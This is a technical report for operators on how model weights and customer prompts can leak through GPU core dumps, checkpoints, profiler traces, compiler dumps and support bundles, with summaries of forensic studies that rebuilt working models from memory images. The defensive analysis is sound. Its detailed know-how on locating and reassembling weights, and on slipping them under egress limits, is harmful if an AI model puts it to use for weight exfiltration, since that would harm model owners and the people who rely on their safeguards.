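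One of NVIDIA's newer flags suppresses the core dump file and logs only the details of the exception, which in You's examples included the name of the routine. NVIDIA added this log-only mode to its debugger in version 13.3. Another flag removes the check that keeps faulty threads from exiting. NVIDIA says this check may reduce performance, but removing it risks missing some faults. A fleet could run with both flags and send only text off the host.

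### What an operator can enforce outside the process

All these settings are environment variables or driver calls, so whoever controls the process can change them. According to NVIDIA's reference, variables set before CUDA starts permanently override driver calls. If an operator's launch configuration switches dumps off and sets the skip flags, a later library call should not be able to turn full dumps on. But code that runs early in the server can set the variables itself, as the test script in the forum thread does before it loads PyTorch, the library that does the GPU work. The launch configuration therefore protects against a forgotten debugging call, but not against someone who can edit the server's code.

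An intruder with that much control doesn't need a dump, because ordinary driver calls can copy the weights out of GPU memory. Controls outside the process mainly prevent accidents and stop people who are allowed to debug a server but not to read its weights.

According to NVIDIA's manual, debugging inside a Docker container requires the PTRACE capability, a permission to inspect other processes. A platform can restrict access to the debugger by not granting this capability, though an administrator of the host can still attach from outside the container. The platform can also limit who may open a shell in the container, and so who can reach the pipe that triggers a dump.

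Limiting storage is another control. The kernel's core dump size limit does not help, because NVIDIA's driver writes the GPU file itself. If the server's file system is read-only except for a 1 GB volume, for example, reduced dumps fit and full ones do not. The driver may leave a truncated file behind, so the volume deserves the same protection as the weights. If dumps go to a directory that outlives the container, an operator can keep that directory inside the protected zone. A dump streamed through a pipe bypasses disk limits, so the last control has to be a network cap on outgoing data.

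If a background process holds the weights on the GPU and shares them with the server, a dump of the server may lack them, while a dump of the background process would contain them all. According to NVIDIA's manual, the debugger cannot read GPU memory that a program imported from another process. The manual's remark covers the debugger and not the dumps the driver writes itself, so this needs a test with a model whose weights have no value.

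### AMD GPUs and other accelerators

AMD's ROCm platform has its own version of the GDB debugger, which can open core dumps that include GPU state, and the ROCm runtime can write such a dump after a memory fault. The settings have different names from NVIDIA's, and the defaults may differ too, so AMD's dumps may be on even where NVIDIA's are off. The Linux driver for AMD GPUs separately saves a record after it resets a hung GPU, but this record is mostly hardware registers and is a much smaller risk than a copy of GPU memory.

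Many customers use other accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, through a cloud provider that controls the driver and the host. These customers need the provider to tell them whether a crash can save the chip's memory, where the file goes and which of the provider's staff can read it.

### Checkpoint images

A checkpoint saves a running program so that it can continue later, possibly on another machine. It has to contain the GPU's memory, so a checkpoint of a model server contains all the weights, and no skip flag applies.

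On Linux, the usual tool for this is CRIU, which stops a process and writes its memory and open files to disk. CRIU cannot read an NVIDIA GPU's memory by itself, so NVIDIA's driver first blocks new GPU work, waits for current work to finish, copies the GPU's memory into host memory and releases the GPU. CRIU then saves the process like any other. As with hibernation, the saved memory includes regions marked with MADV_DONTDUMP. A CRIU plug-in does a similar job for AMD GPUs.

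Between those two steps, the weights are in host memory even if the server normally keeps no copy there. Some operators suspend servers this way to lend the GPU to another program, without writing an image. A virtual machine snapshot taken while the weights are in host memory contains them. A host core dump may also contain them, depending on how the driver allocated its copy.

Engineers can use a checkpoint for diagnosis, for example by moving a malfunctioning server to a test machine. A checkpoint is a greater risk than a core dump of the same size because a thief needs only compatible hardware and software to run it again. With a core dump, the thief has to work out which bytes belong to which part of the model, and experiments have shown how well this works. Checkpointing may also become more common. *5 CUDA 13.3 updates for GPU developers*, a third-party summary from oracore.dev, reports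 that NVIDIA's Python library for CUDA now supports it on Linux.

The same technique speeds up serverless hosting, in which a provider starts a model server when requests arrive and stops it when they end. Loading weights and compiling GPU code can take minutes, so some platforms restore each new server from a snapshot of a running one. The provider keeps this snapshot for as long as the model is in use and copies it to every host that may need it. The snapshot should therefore follow the same rules as the original weight files, but a platform may treat it as cached start-up data, with looser access controls and no record of copies.

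An operator can keep most of the weights out of a fast-start image by putting the vLLM server into level 2 of its sleep mode before taking the image. The image should then hold only the small remainder that vLLM backs up at that level. After each restore, the server has to load the weights from their protected files again, so the image saves compilation time but not loading time.

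## Profiler traces, allocation records and debugging bundles

Core dumps and checkpoints contain weights because they copy memory. The tools engineers use to diagnose a server that is slow or has run out of GPU memory mostly record events instead, such as the start and end of a GPU routine or a request for a block of memory. These records can still run to gigabytes, and some have names like "memory snapshot", so operators can't tell from a file's size or name whether it contains weights. They can usually find out from the tool's documentation.

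### Allocation records

PyTorch calls its allocation record a memory snapshot. The record lists every segment of GPU memory that PyTorch has obtained and the blocks within each segment. For each block it gives the address, the size, whether a tensor (an array of numbers) is using it, and the chain of function calls that reserved it. PyTorch's *Understanding CUDA Memory Usage* (2023) gives the full definition of the format, which has no field for the numbers in a tensor, so the file does not contain weights despite its name. *Debugging PyTorch memory use with snapshots* (zdevito, 2022) describes a format with the same kinds of information.

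A PyTorch allocation history doesn't contain model weights, but it can be as big as a file that does. When an engineer turns the history on, PyTorch adds an entry for each allocation and release. Each entry takes several kilobytes, and the default settings put no practical limit on the number of entries. At 4 KB each, 500,000 entries take up 2 GB. Recording an entry takes only about two microseconds, so PyTorch suggests considering leaving the history on in production. Kaichao You advises against leaving GPU core dumps enabled there. Allocation records are therefore among the files most likely to come from a live server with a valuable model.

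An allocation record reveals the shape of the model. Suppose each layer has a matrix of 8,192 by 28,672 numbers, stored in two bytes each and split evenly across eight GPUs. Each GPU then has a block of 58,720,256 bytes per layer, and a reader who sees that size recur can count the layers and make a good guess at the dimensions. The addresses in the record are more sensitive, because they show which bytes belong to which array when combined with a full GPU core dump of the same process. The record and the dump should not go into the same archive or storage folder, even though an engineer working on a memory fault may well want both.

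The format also lets a program attach its own notes to an allocation. These are normally harmless labels, but PyTorch does not control what the program puts in them.

### What a profiler trace contains

The PyTorch profiler records the name, start and end of each operation. PyTorch lists options that add input shapes, the memory each operation reserved, the line of source code and an estimate of the arithmetic involved, but none of them saves a tensor's values. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.profiler.profiler* warns that recording shapes makes the profiler temporarily hold references to the tensors. This delays the release of their memory, so a core dump taken during profiling could contain slightly more tensor data than usual, but the delay adds no tensor data to the trace file.

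In vLLM, an engineer has to configure the profiler when starting the server, and can then start a recording with one HTTP request and stop it with another. By default, vLLM records source lines and leaves out tensor shapes, but the request that starts a recording can override this, so the launch configuration does not determine what the trace reveals. The vLLM project tells its users never to turn profiling on, because it slows inference. Other projects treat it as an ordinary tool for live servers. *Online Profiling*, from the inference engine xLLM, describes the same pair of requests as a way to trace an online service without restarting it, and Red Hat (2025) shows its customers how to profile a vLLM server in a container.

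The Red Hat guide then shows how to build a container image with NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, which records calls to the GPU driver and the routines that follow. It records the size and duration of each copy to the GPU but not the data copied, so loading a model appears as a series of large transfers. NVIDIA's *User Guide* includes a command that exports reports to other formats, and a rule that recognises reports by their original file extension will miss the exported versions. An operator should also check whether a report includes the server's environment variables and terminal output, where a password or a customer's prompt is most likely to appear.

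Even a trace that contains no prompts can reveal a secret model's design in some detail. The vLLM documentation prints a sample Nsight Systems summary, apparently of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model used in its example commands. The names of the GPU routines show the number format (bfloat16, a two-byte type), the activation function, the position encoding method and the GPU generation. The position routine ran 18,912 times and the normalisation routine 37,824 times, exactly twice as often, as one would expect with two normalisation steps in every layer. The model has 32 layers, and 18,912 is 32 times 591, so anyone who knew that the server had run 591 steps could have worked out the number of layers from the summary.

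vLLM also puts each process's position in the split into the name of its trace file. The name can say which copy of the model the process belongs to, which group of layers it runs and which strip of each matrix it holds. A full set of file names shows how the operator divided the model. On its own this is a modest leak, but it would help someone who had collected slices of weights from dumps of several GPUs and had to put them in order.

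Traces of open models contain nothing confidential, and the vLLM project publishes its weekly profiling traces on a public dashboard. Engineers used to sharing traces this openly may not hesitate to attach a trace of a private model to a bug report.

### How large traces get

The nine routines in the vLLM sample ran about 187,000 times in roughly 22 seconds of GPU work. At an assumed 300 bytes per record, that makes 56 MB, or about 9 GB for an hour of continuous work on one GPU. Host CPU events and their source lines would add to this, but compression, which vLLM applies by default, would greatly reduce the size.

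Engineers usually record much less than an hour. HTA's *Trace Collection*, the guide to a library that analyses PyTorch traces, gives an example that skips a program's first steps and then records two. vLLM's documentation advises sending only a few requests while the profiler runs, and reports that saving the data for about 100 requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes around ten minutes on an H100 GPU. The request that starts a recording can also set a maximum number of steps. Most traces should therefore fit under an egress limit, so an operator has little reason to exempt them.

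### Nsight Compute and the memory it saves

Nsight Compute examines single GPU routines much more closely, and it copies weights, though apparently not into its report. A GPU can count only a few kinds of hardware event at a time, so the tool reruns the same routine and counts different events on each pass. In a small example in NVIDIA's *Nsight Compute CLI*, one routine takes 46 passes. Every pass has to start from the same data, so the tool saves all the GPU memory the routine can access, finds out which parts the routine changes, and restores those parts before each pass, according to NVIDIA's *Kernel Profiling Guide*.

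The routine can normally reach the whole model, so the saved copy includes the weights. The tool keeps the copy in GPU memory if there is room and otherwise moves it to host memory. On the server from the previous section, with 72 GB in use on each 80 GB card, 8 GB would be free, so at least 64 GB per GPU would have to go to the host. A host dump or snapshot made at that moment could contain the weights, as it could during a checkpoint.

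The report file does not appear to include the saved copy. NVIDIA's guide says the copy is stored in GPU memory or host memory and does not mention the report. According to the tool's list of options, the report contains measurements, launch settings and compiled GPU code, with source code added only on request, and no option adds the contents of memory. This evidence comes only from documentation, but an operator can easily check it by profiling a worthless model of several gigabytes and looking at the size of the report.

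The compiled code may be worth protecting even apart from the weights. In *How to embed source code information with nsight compute cli*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user who had moved a report to a local computer could see only the GPU's low-level instructions there. A company that writes its own fast GPU routines would disclose those instructions in every report it shared. According to NVIDIA's release notes, Nsight Compute now also has an AI chat assistant whose answers link to measurements and source lines in the report. Such a company should find out where the assistant sends users' questions.

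The tool makes no copy if it needs only one pass. It also makes no copy in application replay mode, where it restarts the whole program for each pass, which for a large model means loading the weights dozens of times.

### Compiler dumps

The XLA compiler turns programs written with JAX, TensorFlow or PyTorch into code for GPUs and Google's TPU chips. For debugging, it can save its intermediate versions of a program, by default as text files that list the operations and their shapes. OpenXLA's *Dump HLO Computations* advises users to attach three of these files to a bug report.

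Whether such a file contains the weights depends on how the programmer wrote the model. Sharif (2018), in *Understanding HLO IR dumps for an example CNN architecture*, asked the compiler's developers about this for a small image model. Usually the program receives its weights as inputs, and the compiler records only their shape. A programmer can also build the weights into the program as constants, sometimes by accident, and the compiler then saves them. In JAX this happens when a function uses an array defined outside it. The text form normally abbreviates long constants, but a machine-readable form, which the user has to request, keeps them in full.

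One option always saves the inputs. It produces what OpenXLA calls an HLO snapshot, which contains the compiled program and its input data so that a developer can rerun the computation. For a language model, the inputs are the weights and the prompt tokens. Snapshots are saved as Protocol Buffers files, which normally cannot exceed 2 GB, so the option will probably fail on a whole large model, but a single layer or a small draft model would fit.

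Developers can often do without the snapshot, because OpenXLA's tool for rerunning a computation can fill in fake data of the right shape. That is enough to reproduce a crash or a slow routine, but not a fault that depends on particular values.

### Options that write tensor values

Developers who port a model to new software compare its results layer by layer with those of the original. To support this, SGLang, another open-source inference server, has a debugging setting that writes a running model's tensors to a folder. These are mainly intermediate results, the values passed between layers, so the files look less sensitive than weights.

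A dump of layer inputs and outputs can reveal a model's weights even if it doesn't contain them. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying a list of *n* numbers by a matrix to get a list of *m* numbers. The matrix has *n* × *m* entries, and *n* independent pairs of input and output determine all of them, apart from rounding errors. These pairs take up *n* × (*n* + *m*) numbers, so a dump that determines a matrix is always larger than the matrix. But each token supplies one pair, so a single long document might be enough for a matrix with 8,192 inputs. An operator should therefore handle a dump of layer inputs and outputs like a dump of weights unless it covers only a few tokens.

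PyTorch can record a workload as an execution trace, a graph of operations that engineers can later replay on other hardware. For most tensors, the trace needs only their shapes. PyTorch's *Add execution_trace_observer as an optional argument to profiler* identifies the embedding lookup, which turns each token into a list of numbers, as an operation that depends on its data. Replaying it accurately requires the real token IDs, which anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn back into the prompt. A trace that saved them would expose customers' text, though not the weights.

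Logs usually leak much less. When a program prints a PyTorch tensor with more than 1,000 entries, PyTorch by default shows only the first three and last three along each dimension, which is 36 numbers for a large matrix. A developer can turn this off with one line of code, and a single error message can then contain an entire matrix. Server software may also log the request that caused an error, including the prompt, which is a privacy problem even if no weights leak.

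### What goes into a debugging bundle

NVIDIA's drivers come with a script that collects information about the driver and the system for a bug report. According to Debian's *nvidia-bug-report.sh*, the script needs administrator rights and writes one compressed log, which the user can email to NVIDIA or include in a report on its Linux forum. On servers with Blackwell GPUs, a plain run leaves out some low-level data that support staff need, including the state of the links between GPUs, the values of internal GPU registers and raw diagnostic segments from the firmware. Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs* explains how to produce a report for these GPUs.

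The registers presumably hold hardware status values, not the numbers a routine is working on. Raw firmware data is harder to judge because only NVIDIA can interpret it. It is very unlikely to contain a useful amount of weights, but a customer cannot confirm that by reading the file.

Broader support archives are a greater risk because the tools that build them usually select files by location. Engineers who want GPU core dumps to outlive the container have to save them outside it, and the server log folder is an obvious choice. If a support tool archives that folder months later for an unrelated network fault, it will include the core dump, and the engineer running the tool may not know the dump exists.

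The support technician who receives a debugging bundle sees one compressed file with a ticket number. Neither its size nor the file names inside reliably show whether it contains weights. A very large archive might contain them, but it might also hold only a long trace or an allocation record, and a core dump cut short by a size limit can be small. PyTorch saves allocation records in pickle, Python's general storage format, which programmers also use to save weights, so a file called snapshot.pickle could be either. The technician would have to open the file to find out, and by then any weights would already have left the operator's zone.

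A debugging bundle can leave a host on a USB drive, and a cap on outgoing network traffic would not count those bytes. In *How to gather and export NVIDIA bug report logs*, Exxact, which sells GPU servers, tells customers to copy the report to a USB drive.

A bundle is easier to check before the operator sends it. The collection tool can list the files in it and the program that made each one, so that someone on the operator's side can look for dumps. An automatic check can recognise an ordinary core dump from its first few bytes, but systemd compresses the dumps it stores, so the check has to unpack files first.

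### Sorting the files into three classes

An operator can turn all this into a simple export rule by giving each kind of file one of three classes.

| File | Weights inside? | Option or condition |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch allocation record | Never | None documented |
| PyTorch, Nsight Systems or Nsight Compute profile | Never | None documented |
| NVIDIA bug report | Never, with some doubt about raw firmware data | None documented |
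| XLA compiler dump | Only under a named option | HLO snapshots; also the machine-readable form if the program has weights as constants |
| Server log | Only under a named option | Printing of full tensors |
| Dump of layer inputs and outputs | Only under a named option | The tensor-dump setting itself |
| Process or kernel core dump | By default | Exclusions can remove most or all weights |
| GPU core dump | By default, once someone switches dumps on | skip_global_memory removes them |
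| Snapshot with memory, checkpoint | By default | None that keeps the file usable for restoring, except level 2 sleep beforehand |
| Debugging bundle | Same as the most sensitive file in it | Depends on the folders the tool copies |

"Never" should mean that the tool's documentation lists no way to write tensor values and that a test with a worthless model confirms this. The class applies to one version of the tool, because a later version may add an option to write them. If the documentation doesn't cover tensor values and nobody has run a test, it is safest to treat the file as containing weights.

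For files in the middle class, the operator needs to know which options were on. The launch configuration is unreliable if an HTTP request or a line of code can change the options later, so the tool that writes the file should also record its settings. A file without that record should be classed with the core dumps.

The classes cover only accidental leaks. An intruder on the host can hide weights in the notes of an allocation record, or name a file of weights as if it were a profiler trace. An export rule that lets files through by name would help them, so even files in the "never" class should count against the egress limit.

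## Experiments that rebuilt working models from memory images

The export classes above treat a dump that contains weights like a weight file. But a weight file lists the name and shape of every block of numbers in it, while a dump is just the bytes a program had in memory when it stopped, so somebody could have every weight of a model and still be unable to find them or put them in order. Digital forensics researchers have tested how hard it is to overcome this, because they want to study models on crashed or seized machines.

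### AI Psychiatry

In *AI Psychiatry* (2024), Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues set out to help investigators work out why a deployed model misbehaved. Their example is a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. The car's model has kept learning on the road, so the manufacturer's stored copy no longer matches it, and the only exact copy may be in the car's memory. An attacker may also have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer the attacker chose.

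The AiP tool takes an image of a machine's main memory and an image of its GPU memory, and rebuilds the model as a running program on another computer. The researchers copied all of the host's physical memory, then immediately took the GPU image with the dump-on-request function in NVIDIA's debugging tools. The GPU image was therefore an ordinary GPU core dump, the kind an engineer might take from a hung model server.

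The experiments covered five model designs, each in three versions of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch, for a total of 30 cases. Four of the designs work on images and one classifies film reviews. The models had between 0.9 million and 94.6 million weights, and all ran on a single consumer graphics card.

AiP recovered every layer and weight in all 30 cases. The researchers then ran each rebuilt model on the original's test data, and its accuracy matched the original's to a tenth of a percentage point. The largest model and its rebuilt copy both scored 97.3 per cent on a test set of about 1,600 traffic signs, where two extra mistakes would have changed the published figure. The scores are the same across the three versions of each framework, which suggests that the 30 cases are ten trained models, each run under three software versions.

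Recovery time depended mostly on the framework. PyTorch models took between 74 seconds and 11 minutes, and TensorFlow models between 17 minutes and almost six hours. One image model with 16.5 million weights took 95 seconds under PyTorch 1.10 and more than four hours under TensorFlow 2.3. In PyTorch, the model's records lead directly to each tensor. TensorFlow links the two more loosely, so AiP had to search for candidates and discard stale ones (849 in one case). The PyTorch times are the relevant ones for most language models, since vLLM and many other inference servers run on PyTorch.

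The number of weights made much less difference. Under TensorFlow 2.3, a model with 2.8 million weights took slightly longer than one with 94.6 million. Most of the work is finding the tensors and matching them to layers, and a bigger model can have fewer tensors. A model's size alone is therefore unlikely to make this step slow, although a larger dump takes longer to copy and read.

The researchers also took ten images, five minutes apart, of two models that were still training. Each rebuilt model matched the original's accuracy when the image was taken and responded to the planted backdoor just as often. An inference host is an easier case because its weights do not change between the host image and the GPU image.

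Someone who holds a rebuilt model can also inspect and change its weights, which querying the original does not allow. In the car scenario, a detection method that could only send the model inputs never found the backdoor, while one that examined the rebuilt model's weights found it in every poisoned case. This access helps an investigator, but a thief could use it to retrain the model or try to remove its safeguards.

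### The map in host memory

For defenders, the most important finding by Oygenblik and colleagues is that GPU memory holds only long runs of numbers, with no labels to show where one tensor ends and the next begins. The framework keeps the labels in the host's memory, including each layer's name and type, each tensor's shape, and the GPU address where its numbers start, so AiP needed the host image to interpret the GPU image.

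A host core dump can therefore be sensitive even if it contains no weights. If a server memory-maps its weights from a file and keeps no other copy on the host, its dump is small and looks harmless, but it should still contain the map. Marking the weight buffers with MADV_DONTDUMP does not remove the map, because its labels sit elsewhere in the program's working memory.

A single GPU fault can produce both halves of what is needed to rebuild a model, because a host core dump normally follows the GPU core dump. The researchers imaged all of the host's memory. A core dump of only the process that runs the model would probably also work, because that process holds the labels, but the published tests do not cover that case. The simplest way to keep a fault from producing both halves is to leave global memory out of the GPU dump. If engineers need global memory, the operator can at least store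 the two dumps where no single account can read both.

Oygenblik and colleagues probably overstate the difficulty when they call it impossible to tell where tensors start and end in GPU memory without the host's records. Other sources, such as a PyTorch allocation record, can reveal part of the layout. The tensor shapes of a published model are public, and a company that fine-tunes one usually keeps them. Servers also usually put weights in large, mostly unbroken stretches of GPU memory, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting served models. An earlier attack relied on this, and on the assumption that layers reach the GPU in model order, to reconstruct weights from the traffic between host and GPU.

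*GPUBreach* (2026) used weights dumped from GPU memory to identify which family of open models a fine-tuned model came from, but left rebuilding a working model to future work. A GPU dump without its host dump is harder to use, but nobody seems to have measured how much harder, so it is safest to give the GPU dump the same protection as the weight file.

*CloakLM* proposes scrambling the layout of GPU memory to make a copy less useful. Its threat model includes an adversary who reads the card's memory directly, but assumes the host is trustworthy. That assumption fits debugging files badly, because the server has to know the scrambled layout to use the weights, so a host core dump may well contain the key. Scrambling would help most when only the GPU dump leaves the protected zone.

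In 2024 Oygenblik and colleagues considered countermeasures of this sort. They expected renaming layers to achieve very little, because the framework still has to give the GPU real addresses and shapes. They thought changes at the GPU level could defeat AiP, but would require redesigning the GPU interface, the driver and the framework.

### Recovering the code as well

The weights run only with matching code. For a standard design the code is public, but many companies modify an open model and keep their changes private. *Achieving Zen*, published in February 2026 by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, largely the same group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes a tool that recovers the model's code from memory along with the weights, then identifies the open model it came from. One intended use is licence enforcement, when a developer suspects that a product contains its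 model.

The researchers tested Zen on 21 models: seven open base models and two customised versions of each. Fifteen were image models and six were language models, and the largest was Llama 3 with 8.0 billion weights. Zen matched every model to the correct base, even one in which 83 per cent of the functions differed from the base. The rebuilt versions of all 15 image models scored the same as the originals.

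For comparison, the team considered exporting the recovered weights to a common exchange format, as earlier work had proposed. This would work for the seven base models and one customised model but fail for the other 13, because the format needs a definition of every non-standard layer. A thief with the weights of a heavily customised model would also need those definitions, so keeping the code private offers modest protection. However, Python programs keep their compiled code in ordinary memory, so a host dump can contain it too.

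The language-model results are weaker evidence. For three small models, the validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on, changed by at most 0.02. The researchers attribute the difference to having resumed training. They had no access to the original training data for the three Llama models, so they ran each rebuilt model on 100 samples of web text and read the output, looking for reasonable text and awareness of context. They report 100 per cent success, but a model with some damaged weights may still write plausible text. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the team could have compared the recovered numbers with the download one by one, but it does not report doing so. The result supports the claim that the researchers recovered a working 8-billion-parameter model from a memory image, but it does not show that the copy was exact.

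It is also unclear whether the Llama weights were in GPU memory, host memory or both. The test machine had one NVIDIA A6000 GPU and 64 GB of host memory, but the researchers describe taking images only of the host. Zen builds on AiP, which can read GPU images, so they may have taken one without describing it. Otherwise, the weights must also have been in host memory, where they would fit easily at 16 GB (two bytes per weight), and a host image alone would have contained the complete model.

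Llama 3 is also an example of why larger language models may not be harder to reassemble. Its 8.0 billion weights sit in 291 tensors, whereas an image model with 60 million weights in the earlier PyTorch tests had 777 separate pieces of data on the GPU. Llama 3 has fewer pieces, though each is far larger.

### Images that engineers make in order to restore them

A joint checkpoint of host and GPU memory needs no forensic reconstruction, because it contains both the model's weights and the record of where they sit in memory. *CRIUgpu* (2025) reports tests of such checkpoints on A100 and H100 data-centre cards, with models as large as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. GPU memory made up more than 80 per cent of each checkpoint, and often more than 90 per cent for the larger models.

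A server can sometimes be restored from a snapshot file that leaves out the weights. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) describes a snapshot of a model server that has loaded but not yet accepted any requests, so it contains no customer conversations. The weights are usually the largest part that remains. In the Dynamo design, they can stay in GPU memory owned by something other than the server process, and the server reconnects to them after it restarts. The designers wanted faster recovery, since a smaller file loads faster, but leaving out the weights also makes the file much safer to store. The file still contains the host process, and so probably a good part of the map.

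### Phone apps and conversations

People can inspect their own phones, so mobile app developers have had more reason to protect model weights from users. According to *AI Psychiatry*, an earlier study by Sun and colleagues found that about a third of the models it analysed in mobile apps had protection against extraction while the app ran. *Achieving Zen* compares two tools from that study, one that examines an app's files and one that examines the app as it runs. Only the second can recover an encrypted model, because the app has to decrypt the weights to use them.

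More recent work on phones concerns the conversation instead of the model. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues present ORISA, a tool for investigators whose suspect has deleted a chat with a model that runs on the phone. ORISA recovers the text and the conversation cache from memory but takes the model file from the phone's storage, so its results are not evidence about recovering weights from memory.

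The researchers ran 60 sessions in ten Android apps with three small models, and deleted each conversation before copying the app's memory. ORISA recovered all the text and cached data that had been within the model's reading window, plus roughly a third of the older material that the model could no longer use. The researchers then took 30 sessions recovered in a separate test, loaded them on another computer and asked 450 questions. The restored sessions made 35 mistakes, the same number as the originals.

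A server shared by many customers differs from a phone, but a full dump of its GPU memory may also expose conversations that customers believe they have deleted. ORISA also works with llama.cpp, an inference engine written in C++, which suggests that this kind of recovery does not depend on Python.

| Study | Memory images | Largest model | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Psychiatry* | Whole host memory and a GPU core dump | 94.6 million weights | Same test accuracy in all 30 cases |
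| *Achieving Zen* | Whole host memory; no GPU image described | 8.0 billion weights | Same scores for 15 image models; close loss for three small language models; people read the Llama output |
| *CRIUgpu* | Joint host and GPU checkpoint | 8 billion parameters | Restore of the saved program |
| Xu and colleagues | Memory of one phone app, with the model file from storage | Small phone models | Same numbers of right and wrong answers to 450 questions |

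### What the experiments leave open

All the recovered models fitted on one GPU, so neither AiP nor Zen has had to join slices from several. A model with a trillion parameters has 125 times as many weights as Llama 3, and at two bytes each they would fill 25 cards of 80 GB, with no room left for conversations. Joining the slices does not look very hard, because each server process should hold labels for its own slice, and the code that does the splitting in inference engines such as vLLM is public. A thief's main difficulty would be collecting a dump of every slice and the matching host records.

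The experiments also did not test Brown and colleagues' assumption that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. If a server splits every matrix across eight GPUs and the thief lacks the memory image from one, an eighth of each matrix is missing. The model would probably not work in that state, but none of these studies tried it.

The evidence on software is somewhat dated, because AiP's tests stop at PyTorch 1.11, released in 2022. However, each additional framework version needed only three to five new definitions, so newer releases are unlikely to be a lasting obstacle. For Zen, Oygenblik and colleagues assume a Python program on a common framework, and they think C++ systems would need considerable engineering but no new idea. They also need a known open model to compare with. Neither set of tests covers a developer that wrote both its own model code and its own framework. Such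 custom code would slow down an outsider, but hardly an employee who can read the source.

Both teams assume they can read the memory unencrypted. Oygenblik and colleagues say that AiP would work on memory collected from inside a trusted execution environment, but they did not test this. The three forensic studies share authors, so they do not independently confirm one another.

Compressing a finished dump, as systemd does, loses no information, and anyone with the whole file can decompress it. When the weights themselves are compressed for serving, the server may pack each number into four bits or fewer in a special layout. The recovery tests include no reported case like this. AiP is designed for ordinary floating-point numbers, so it would need changes to read this format, but the inference engine has to contain code that reads it, and much of that code is public.

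For an operator who relies on size limits, the largest gap in these experiments is partial dumps. AiP requires complete images, and neither team reports a test with a truncated one. The usefulness of a truncated dump probably depends on which part is missing. The host's labels take up little space compared with the weights, so the Linux option that writes the smallest blocks first might preserve them even when a limit cuts the host dump to a fraction of its size. If the GPU dump from the same crash is complete, the limit on the host file may do little to protect the weights.

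## How much of a model a size limit lets through

An operator can calculate how much of a model a size limit lets through, and how long small files would take to add up to the whole model, even without a recovery test on truncated dumps.

A model of *P* parameters, stored in *b* bits each, takes up *P* × *b* / 8 bytes. Suppose the hosts export *n* diagnostic files a day and no file may be larger than *s* bytes. The shortest time in which the whole model could leave, in days, is

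(*P* × *b* / 8) / (*n* × *s*)

The French developer Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that Mistral's documentation lists 1.05 trillion parameters in total. At 8 bits each, the formula gives 1.05 TB, and Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) puts the official 8-bit version at over 1 TB. The same calculation applies to a secret model of the same size.

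If the operator allows a thousand files a day of up to 100 MB each, 100 GB can leave every day. At that rate, all of Large 4 could leave in a calculated 10.5 days. Both limits are assumptions, but a large fleet could easily produce a thousand logs, traces and reduced dumps a day.

The formula needs the total number of parameters. Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each piece of text. Its developer also advertises the number of parameters in use at any moment, about 52 billion. Putting that number into the formula would give 52 GB, a twentieth of the real size. Spider's Web points out that a running server needs the other experts too, because the model uses different ones for different tasks.

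### What a per-file limit stops

A per-file limit works well against accidents. All the examples on Large 4's model card run on eight GPUs, News.at reports. If the server splits the 8-bit weights evenly, each GPU holds about 131 GB, so a full dump of one GPU is at least 1,300 times larger than a 100 MB limit allows. Even a 10 GB limit would stop it. The margin matters because one fault can hit all eight GPUs at once. Large 4's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, has 675 billion parameters, and Mistral's sample launch command also splits it over eight GPUs. At 8 bits, that is roughly 84 GB per GPU, still far above both limits.

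Compressing a model for serving makes its weights smaller but can put a larger share of them into each dump. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the 4-bit version takes up about 610 GB and that Mistral asks for four NVIDIA B200 or B300 GPUs to run it. Each GPU then holds about 150 GB, a quarter of the model. According to Spider's Web, the team at Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, also ran the model on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory, presumably in a more compressed version, since the 4-bit one would not fit. The processor and graphics chip share that memory, so a single memory image would hold the whole compressed model.

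The margin is much thinner for small models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 3 GB at 16 bits, which is 30 files of 100 MB. A company can also customise a large public model such as Large 4 by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server applies on top of the unchanged model. Only the adapter is then confidential. If it were 1 per cent of the model's size, it would be about 10 GB, a tenth of one day's allowance in the example above. A limit that is adequate for the largest model on a fleet may therefore give the other models almost no protection.

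### How far weights compress

Compression lowers *b*, so the same limit lets more of the model through. This matters mainly for deliberate theft, because an intruder on the host can compress the weights before exporting them, while an engineer who exports a dump by mistake sends the weights in whatever form the server held them.

Lossless compression, which restores every number exactly, does not help a thief much. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most language models use, the sign and fraction take up half of each number's bits. These bits look almost random in a trained model, so no lossless tool can shrink the file much below half its size. The same is true of the usual 8-bit floating-point format, where the sign and fraction take up four of the eight bits. This floor is derived from the formats, not measured, and real savings are probably a good deal smaller. Even at the floor, the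 8-bit version of Large 4 would need 5.3 days instead of 10.5.

Lossy compression, which keeps only an approximation of each number, shrinks a model much further. People who want to run large models on modest hardware already use it. Lautier lists community versions of Large 4 at between 302 and 378 GB in 2 bits and at 233 GB in 1 bit, and notes that no public measurement shows how much quality they lose. The labels understate the size. The "1-bit" version works out at about 1.8 bits per parameter and the official 4-bit version at about 4.6, presumably because some parts of the model stay in a finer format. Unsloth's *MiniMax M3* describes a model of about 428 billion parameters that takes up 855 GB in 16 bits, almost exactly what the formula predicts, and 128 GB in "1-bit" form, which is really 2.4 bits per parameter. Dividing the file size by the number of parameters is therefore more reliable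 than going by the label.

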